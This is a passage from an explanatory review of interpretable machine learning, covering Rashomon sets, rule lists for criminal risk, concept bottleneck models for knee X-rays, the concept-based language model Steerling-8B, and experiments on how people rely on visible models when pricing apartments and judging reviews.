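More variable errors make training results a worse guide to new cases. For n training cases, error variance at most σ² and |R| models in the set, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

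true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √[(2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ)]

This is only an upper limit. It rises with σ², but that doesn't prove the gap itself grows. The gap did grow in experiments that added noise to four real datasets.

The researchers claim that analysts who notice the gap switch to a simpler class of models. They simulated this behavior by using a standard validation procedure to select the size of a decision tree, and the procedure selected smaller trees as they added noise.

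Finally, the Rashomon set makes up a larger share of the models in a simpler class. They prove this for fully grown decision trees under assumptions about the data, and observe it in 19 datasets. In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, adding noise also increased the number of near-best trees on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

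Even a large share doesn't show that simple models predict as well as complex ones, because the definition compares each model only with the best in its own class. If all two-question trees predict badly, nearly all of them may belong to the set. To find out whether a simple model does as well as a complex one, researchers still have to train the complex model and compare the two on new cases.

### Where the argument is weaker

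In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always has the same correct label, so an image classifier can come close to perfect accuracy, and a simple model may be far less accurate. Short rules also make little sense for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing.

Rudin's view that language is a problem without noise is harder to accept, because many words could follow "The bank refused her". Yet large networks predict the next word much better than simple models do. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that the gap between training error and true error shrinks as n grows, so there is less need to simplify when there is an enormous amount of text. Noise favours simple models mainly when data are limited. Another obstacle, which Moshkovitz and colleagues note, is that there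 is no established readable form for a large language model.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin answers that he was grading CART's greedy trees, and that modern programs find much better ones. She also describes predicting manhole fires in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers could read the simpler model. Their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

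She goes too far in saying that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". Tabular foundation models now beat EBMs on most TabArena datasets, although they had almost no advantage on the heart-attack survey. On tabular data, readable models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones, and sometimes just as accurate, but the difference has to be measured for each problem.

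### Unfair rules, trade secrets and long lists

Among people who faced no new charge, Angelino and colleagues' short rule lists wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, much as the secret COMPAS score did. The lists don't use race, and CORELS left it out even when the researchers made it available. But Black people in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. Angelino and colleagues say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, but that people can debate a published rule more easily.

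The records may be biased because they show who was charged rather than who committed a crime. If police charge one group more readily for the same conduct, an optimal list will rate that group as more dangerous, and nothing in the list will reveal the mistake. Publishing a formula also doesn't prevent clerical errors. The Public Safety Assessment, an open score with nine factors, has been miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

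Companies have a reason to keep their models secret, since nobody would pay for each use of three rules printed in a journal. Vendors also argue that people could cheat a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, as when somebody raises a credit score by repaying debts. Her reply works for criminal records, which defendants can't easily alter, but less well for COMPAS questions such as how often somebody has moved house in the past year. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how accurate readable models are. She concedes that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work.

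Rule lists also become hard to read as they grow. On the New York police data, CORELS produced two rules with λ at 0.04, three at 0.01, and between six and ten at 0.0025. The tenth rule applies only to people who match none of the first nine, so a reader has to keep all nine in mind. Rudin suggests a partial remedy for long models that list separate grounds for refusal. A bank with hundreds of such grounds can show an applicant the one that applied to her. This fully explains her refusal, but an auditor still has to read them all.

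### Many good models, many explanations

When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, all ten runs gave the same two rules. They predict a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the earlier list predicts a new charge because he is young and male, while this one predicts none. Each explanation is faithful to its list, but neither gives the court's reason for using one list and not the other.

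Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. A court could prefer the list that doesn't use sex. But the data don't determine that choice, so whoever makes it decides how the court treats this man. Semenova, Chen and colleagues added noise to their datasets, and in most of them the near-best trees then differed more in their predictions for individual cases. So the conditions that make a simple model likely to exist also make the prediction for one person depend more on which model is chosen.

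Recent programs make it easier to see the alternatives, which are hard to search because there are so many. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees up to four questions deep, according to a calculation that *ArborEnum* (2026) cites. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search carefully near the top of a tree and greedily near the bottom, which is orders of magnitude faster than a full search and loses almost no accuracy. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first thousand. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, don't guarantee finding every near-best tree, but they regularly find almost all of them using far less time and memory.

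Earlier programs of this kind worked only after someone had divided variables such as age into bands. *ArborEnum* presents a method that uses the original numbers. It can list every near-best tree for many datasets, and its approximate versions find nearly all of them on harder ones. With such a list, a court could count how many trees predict a new charge for the 19-year-old. If the trees split evenly, the judge would know that the prediction depends on which one someone happened to pick.

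## Routing predictions through named concepts: knee X-rays and the language model Steerling-8B

Curves and short rules work when the input variables are already meaningful, but the pixels of an X-ray aren't. In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second network predicts the answer from those scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their main dataset held 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the arthritis in each knee on a four-point scale from 0 to 3 and scored ten signs of it, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones.

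### Ten concepts between an X-ray and a grade

The model has the form

grade = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g computes the ten concept scores, and f turns those scores into a grade. To build it, Koh and colleagues took an existing image network, resized one layer to ten outputs, and trained each output to match one of the radiologists' scores.

Suppose a smudge on the image produces a high score for bone spurs. A radiologist can set that score to zero and let f compute a new grade. If the grade drops from severe to mild, the severe grade depended on the bone spur score. In the knee X-ray model, f is a small three-layer network, so she has to learn how it combines the concepts by trying changes like this one.

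Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' recorded scores. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

Σ [ grade error + λ · concept error ]

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The team also tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

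| Model | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The knee figures are root mean square errors in grade points. For the knee X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the standard network trained on all of them. For the birds, using concepts raised the error by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

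Knees suit the method unusually well, because radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade. Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified linear case with k concepts, d input variables, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer. With enough training data,

excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ [ (k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / [ σ_Y² + σ_C² ]

If there are far fewer concepts than pixels, and the answer is four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most about 1/5. So concepts help most when there are few of them and experts can label them reliably.

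They can also make a network rely less on accidental clues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7 per cent of the test birds wrong, and the joint concept model got 48.2 per cent wrong. Many species share a concept such as a red wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate the two.

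### Corrections and concept leakage

To simulate a doctor correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the recorded ones. Correcting just two of the ten scores reduced the typical error on knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded scores came mostly from a single radiologist, so one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say that only careful human studies could establish this.

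Correcting the concept scores doesn't always help. When the team trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with λ at 0.01, replacing its concept scores with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. The scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to predict grades from those mismatched scores.

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond its label. For example, a jointly trained network might score bone spurs at 0.95 when the knee is also swollen and at 0.85 when it isn't. Both scores mean that spurs are present, but f can use the difference to adjust the grade. If a doctor, who sees only the label "bone spurs", corrects either score to 1, she unknowingly erases the information about swelling.

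Independent training gives the network no incentive to do this, because errors in the grade never affect g. But f learns only from true scores and then has to work with predicted ones, and Koh and colleagues found the independent model slightly less accurate until somebody corrected the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that the choice of λ matters a great deal for joint training in its experiments on the same knee and bird data. The joint bird model in the table above also used a λ of 0.01, so some of its advantage over the other two concept models may come from leakage.

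Another difficulty is that an incomplete list of concepts can make predictions less accurate. Ten concepts may be enough for knee X-rays, but no short list covers everything a language model has to write about. A designer can restore accuracy by adding a side channel that lets extra information bypass the concepts. But the side channel may carry the same information as a concept, and then changing the concept's score no longer shows what the model would do without that concept.

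### Building a library of 33,732 concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any word it generates to human-understandable concepts. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

Guide Labs first needed text with concept labels. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and had a Mistral language model write short tags for each. After removing duplicates, it had 14 million tags. A clustering program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model rated each cluster's coherence, and about 17,000 failed. The model named the rest, and Guide Labs repeatedly merged near-duplicates until it had a library of 33,732 concepts. That total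 includes concepts from a few lists, covering tone and similar attributes, that the company drew up separately. A smaller model, the annotator, used this library to label about 11 billion chunks of training text.

These labels are rougher than a radiologist's scores. On chunks held back from the annotator's training, the Mistral model rated the predicted labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means weak or tangential and 3 means moderate. The same model had written the tags and named the clusters. In small samples from the earlier stages, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model's.

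Guide Labs also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words with the highest lift:

lift(word, concept) = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "tenant" makes up 0.5 per cent of the words in chunks labelled with landlord law and 0.01 per cent of all words, its lift is 50. Nine people saw only the word lists, named each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They judged 55 per cent of the lists recognisable, 27 per cent borderline and 17 per cent incoherent.

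Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. So the library's names describe the word lists well. However, those lists come from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study can't show whether the model's internal quantities match the names.

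### Splitting one vector into concepts

Steerling-8B is a transformer and a form of diffusion language model. Its developers trained it to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model fills it in over several steps rather than strictly one token at a time.

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's vector h goes straight to the matrix that scores every word in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

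h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ comes from the library. A small network takes h as input and gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The unknown part û works the same way, with 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting both parts. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

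If W_y is the row of the scoring matrix for word y, the word's score is

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

This example uses the sentence "The bank refused her" and two-number vectors with invented values. The last layer produces h = (2.0, 1.0). The scoring rows are (2, 1) for "loan" and (1, 2) for "visa".

| Part | Activation × concept vector | Adds to "loan" | Adds to "visa" |
|---|---|---|---|
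| Known: consumer lending | 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Known: legal disputes | 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concept 7041 | 0.6 × (0.5, 1.0) = (0.3, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.0) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

"Loan" scores one point higher than "visa", which makes it e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Deleting the consumer lending concept while holding the residual fixed lowers the scores to 2.2 for "loan" and 2.0 for "visa". The lead shrinks to 0.2, which makes "loan" about 1.2 times as likely. This calculation doesn't require rerunning the transformer.

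The table also shows how a ranking of contributions can mislead. Concept 7041 makes the second-largest contribution to "loan", but it adds more to "visa". Deleting it would widen the lead of "loan" over "visa" to 1.3 points. Steerling-8B ranks concepts by what they add to the words it produced, so a reader has to compare both columns to see why it produced one word rather than another.

In a real example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one chunk of the answer, the top concepts are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts describe what the passage is about and how it addresses the reader, but not the steps the model took to reach its advice.

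### Training the parts to mean something

Four quantities push the parts towards their intended roles during training. One is the ordinary error in predicting masked words.

Another compares the concept activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the program computes the chance that it occurs at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

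where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

A reconstruction error trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the correctly labelled known concepts leave out of h, which keeps the residual small. An independence penalty discourages correlation between the known and unknown parts. It measures only linear relationships, so the two parts could still share information through nonlinear ones.

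Guide Labs takes two further steps to limit leakage and overuse of the residual. During training, it sometimes deletes the residual at random so the model can't depend on it too heavily. It also replaces the predicted concept activations with the true labels, much as independent training does for the knee X-ray model. It does this every time at first, and half the time later.

A small-scale test shows why these replacements matter. When the researchers reduced them to zero during the main training, the model predicted words just as well and the sum would have been just as exact, but the concept vectors no longer matched their names closely. A language model rated how well the words favoured by each concept vector matched the concept's name, and the average rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacements continued.

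### Tracing outputs to the prompt and to similar training text

To estimate which words of the prompt mattered, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, an existing method. The program starts with the vector for a masked token and moves in small steps to the vector for the real word, measuring at each step how quickly the output score changes. Averaging these rates and multiplying by the total movement gives the word's share:

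share = (T_word − T_mask) · average gradient

Masked tokens appeared throughout the model's training, so masking a word avoids the impossible inputs that SHAP's usual shortcut can create. The steps between a mask and a word are less natural, because a vector halfway between the two never occurs in training.

Steerling-8B can also display training text that resembles its output. It averages the vectors for a chunk, and a separate network converts the average into the format of another model's text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. A search program then finds the nearest matches among the 11 billion training chunks. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the top ten results included the right chunk 96.8 per cent of the time.

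This tests the search, not whether the retrieved text influenced the answer. The February announcement describes the feature as tracing the training data that "drove the output". The technical report more cautiously calls retrieval a proxy for influence, not a causal account. To measure influence, researchers would have to estimate how the output would change if the model had trained without that text. A passage can closely resemble an answer even if the model would have given the same answer without training on it.

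### What the concepts cost in accuracy

Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion language models with and without the concept module, at several sizes, to see whether its cost grew with scale. For each computing budget, the researchers found the model size with the lowest error, then fitted curves of the form

best size ∝ C^α and lowest error ∝ C^β

where C is the amount of computation.

| Model | α (size) | β (error) |
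|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.528 | −0.060 |
| Ordinary with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 | −0.072 |

A more negative β means that error falls faster as computation grows. Both concept versions improve faster, so there is no sign of a growing penalty. But Guide Labs points out that part of this advantage is artificial. The concept library is the same size in every model and takes up about 89 per cent of the smallest one. This makes the smallest model perform badly, so the later improvement looks steeper. In Steerling-8B, the module accounts for only about 4 per cent of the parameters.

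Guide Labs describes the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. The fixed compute budgets for the small concept models differ by a factor of about 31, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. The fitted curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it shows only that the concept model scales predictably. Directly measuring how much the module increases error at full size would require an otherwise identical model without it.

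Guide Labs instead compares it with other developers' models, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. The average covers seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11 per cent, or 6 percentage points, below the other six models' average of 57.8, and nearly 16 points below OLMo 2. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. The models also differ in training data, and none is recent by the standards of 2026. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be a usable small language model. It doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the module and how much to using less computation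 and different data.

Some of the weaknesses came from the main training run rather than from the use of concepts. The run included too little mathematics and code and, towards the end, masked too many words. A second, shorter run with a better mix of data raised the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent.

### Do the concepts become clearer with scale?

Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves as models grow. As the small models increased in size, labels became easier to predict, known and unknown parts overlapped less, the residual contributed less, and concept vectors matched their names better. The trend is real but noisy, with the fitted curves explaining between 50 and 73 per cent of the variation between models.

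Steerling-8B fits most of the trend. The match between its concept vectors and their names scores 3.77 out of 5, close to the predicted 3.87. On the judge's scale, 3 means that some of the favoured words fit the name but many don't, and 4 means that most fit. But more training didn't always help. During the main run, the match score peaked at nearly 4 in the first third and then fell, and known and unknown concepts began to overlap more in the last third.

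The share of predictions that pass through concepts is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "loan" in the example above, this share is (3.0 + 1.2)/(3.0 + 1.2 + 0.8), or 84 per cent. For Steerling-8B the average is 87.6 per cent, slightly below the 91.9 per cent predicted from the small models. The residual accounts for the other 12.4 per cent. Because the 87.6 per cent combines known and unknown concepts, it doesn't show how much comes from the named ones. In the invented example, the named concepts account for 60 per cent and the unknown concept, 7041, for 24 per cent.

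Because the formula ignores plus and minus signs, the share can also overstate how much the concepts contribute to the final score. Suppose the known concepts add 10 points to a word's score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. Concepts then account for 95 per cent by this measure, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

### Steering the output with a concept

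If a concept vector represents the concept it is named after, adding it should move the text towards that concept. To steer Steerling-8B, a program adds the vector to the masked positions in the transformer's later layers. To suppress a concept, the program subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of words associated with that concept.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

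The technical report uses 72 concepts to compare steering with describing the concept in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Description in the prompt, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
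| Steering, after the second run | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but makes the text worse. Even after the second run, steering's combined score only matches prompting's on the earlier version.

Later results complicate Nguyen's claim that these capabilities are a direct consequence of the module's linear structure. After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs traced the failure to the fact that the model had never been trained with injected concepts. During the second run, the researchers injected concept vectors and trained the model to activate the concept and favour words that express it. So the structure supplies a vector to add, but the model had to learn to respond to it. The vector also passes through several opaque layers before it reaches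 the final sum, and their effect on it can't be predicted from the sum.

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chat service built on Steerling-8B. In one demonstration, the model was asked to describe a computer scientist and wrote about a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the answer gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo say this gives more confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. But the concept's name doesn't mention gender. Either the concept carries information about gender that its name leaves out, or suppressing it removed gendered words along with other words for people. One changed description isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether the model would judge male and female applicants equally.

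### What an exact sum can prove

Guide Labs proposes five conditions that make a model inherently interpretable:

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Concepts take part in computing the output | True of the final sum |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what an intervention will do | Exact for changes to the final sum |
| Validity | Training covers the states that interventions create | Masked words throughout, injected concepts in the second run |
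| Interpretation | Names describe what the concepts encode | Average match of 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | Concepts carry enough of the prediction | 87.6 per cent, including unknown concepts |

The conditions are useful because they separate the concepts' meaning from the algebra, which is guaranteed. Replacing the example's vector for consumer lending with (−1, 3), which has nothing to do with lending, leaves the total at exactly 5.0. With an activation of 0.8, the concept now adds 0.8 to "loan", while the residual becomes (2.3, −1.8) and adds 2.8. The only sign of a problem is that the concepts' share falls from 84 to 44 per cent. Swapping the names "consumer lending" and "marine life" wouldn't change any of the numbers, including that share.

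The evidence for interpretability therefore has to come from coverage and the accuracy of the names. Unknown concepts have no names and are trained to reproduce whatever the labels miss. They are easier to inspect than one undivided residual, but they don't explain a prediction any better until someone works out what they encode.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier design without a residual in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. The whole prediction had to come from known and unknown concepts, so concepts covered 100 per cent of it by definition. But performance suffered when Guide Labs tested this design on smaller models. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy was about 31 per cent instead of 36, and guessing would give 25. The company kept the residual. According to the February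 announcement, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is encouraging, but a model can lose information it needs to write well and still choose the right answer from a short list.

A short pseudonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels may make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the final sum, where changing a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the earlier computation, because the module reads h after all 32 layers of the transformer have finished. Those layers may already have determined that the next word will be "loan" for reasons that nobody can see, and "consumer lending" may be active because that word is coming. The explanation would then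 describe the last step correctly but omit how the earlier layers produced the prediction.

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B can answer specified questions about inputs, concepts and similar training text, but doesn't claim that the entire model is understandable. The knee model is also only partly understandable, because nobody can read how g finds a bone spur. A radiologist can still check the X-ray for the spur, but a reader of Steerling-8B's output has no such independent way to check whether "Risk and Danger" was the reason for a piece of advice.

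The company built the model, designed the measures and ran the tests described here, and a single Mistral model judged many of them. Other researchers can check the results because the weights are public. One informative test would be to take a concept with a high match score, look for other information in its activation, such as gender in "sports", and measure how much the output depends on that information.

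### Other ways to build a readable language model

Gao and colleagues survey language models designed to be interpretable. They count a design as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the result. They include designs with side channels but say these trade some fidelity for capability, a description that fits Steerling-8B's residual.

CB-LLM is the model in the survey most similar to Steerling-8B. It also puts named concepts beside an unlabelled channel, but it uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that channel. This is a more direct attempt to prevent overlap than Steerling-8B's linear penalty. According to Guide Labs, however, CB-LLM's concept sets cover narrow tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news by topic.

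Backpack language models give every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, which tend to capture different senses. "Bank" might have one vector related to money and another related to rivers. The model adds up the vectors of the words in the text, with weights that depend on context, and predicts from the total. A reader can inspect the senses and their weights without a concept library, but the transformer that computes the weights remains opaque.

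B-cos networks change the layers themselves. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. A B-cos unit also reduces its output when the input points in a different direction from the weights:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

Here the weight vector has length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the input and θ is the angle between them. If cos θ is 0.5, the unit outputs half of ‖x‖ when B is 1 and a quarter when B is 2. Training therefore favours weights that line up with the evidence for a prediction, and the network's entire computation for one input can be summarised as a weighted sum of the input's parts. Researchers have adapted existing language models this way. The resulting explanations show which words contributed to a prediction but don't name any concepts. Unlike Steerling-8B's final sum, they cover every layer. Researchers also change the layers in weight-sparse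 transformers, removing most connections so that they can trace the rest.

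## Pricing apartments: what people do with a visible model

Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists can misread even a readable model's curves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people made better decisions when they could see a simpler model, a formula that adds up a few numbers. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them.

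### Four displays of the same predictions

Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and a school. The researchers randomly varied two things about the model. It used either two of these variables or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-variable formula was

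price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore comes to $840,000. The eight-variable model kept these three numbers and added six terms. With one exception, the researchers tested people on apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so only the display differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants: about 250 saw each of the four displays, and 252 saw no model. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the real price after each, and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

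| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Gap between the guess and the model's prediction | Smallest with the visible two-variable model |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Gap between the person's estimate and the prediction | No significant difference between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one |
| Noticing a large error | The same gap, for an apartment the model badly overprices | Smaller with a visible formula, so people corrected less of the error |

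Participants would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately if they had followed the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the average errors in this task as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model, and $200,000 for the model alone. Participants were slightly more confident in the visible two-variable model than in the hidden eight-variable one, but they didn't follow it any more closely. Results on ordinary apartments were worst with the visible eight-variable model, which put the most numbers on the screen.

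### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people noticed errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't.

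The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 when the two-variable model predicted $1,190,000. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw a formula did worst. But how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction didn't differ significantly across displays.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes, and the main results were the same.

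The third experiment changed the procedure. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one. Relabelling the hidden model as a human expert made no significant difference either. But people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

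The researchers had two possible explanations. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the odd layout. Or the guessing step in the earlier experiments might have been the cause, because people who could see the formula guessed its inflated price correctly and then stuck close to their own guess. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so guessing can't be the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and among them the difference between visible and hidden formulas was no longer significant. This fits the distraction explanation but doesn't prove it, since the warning directly identified the problem.

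All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model, and participants may have found the formula too crude because it ignored six of the eight facts. The formula did help the researchers themselves, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much the model added per bathroom. It may be more useful for finding a model's weak points than for pricing one apartment after another.

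### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them. One user responds like this:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80) | 72, appropriate | 8, under-reliance |
| Advice wrong (20) | 12, over-reliance | 8, appropriate |

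She gets 72 + 8 = 80 answers right, as many as if she had accepted everything. Her over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

With an explanation that makes all advice more convincing, she accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Her score is still 80, but she catches four of the model's mistakes instead of eight. A researcher who looks only at her accuracy will conclude that the explanation had no effect.

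People's accuracy can also rise because they follow the model more often, whether or not they understand it. Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used models that were more accurate than the participants. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the model 75 per cent, and the model alone 87 per cent. Anything that made people follow that model more often would have raised their scores.

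Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. One group saw the model's advice and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or by an expert, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

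On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 per cent. Those who saw the model's confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer scored 88 per cent. No explanation significantly improved on showing the model's confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes.

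A recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had slightly more favourable results. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single merged recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of data. However, the explanations' effect on whether people accepted advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

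### Making people think before they accept

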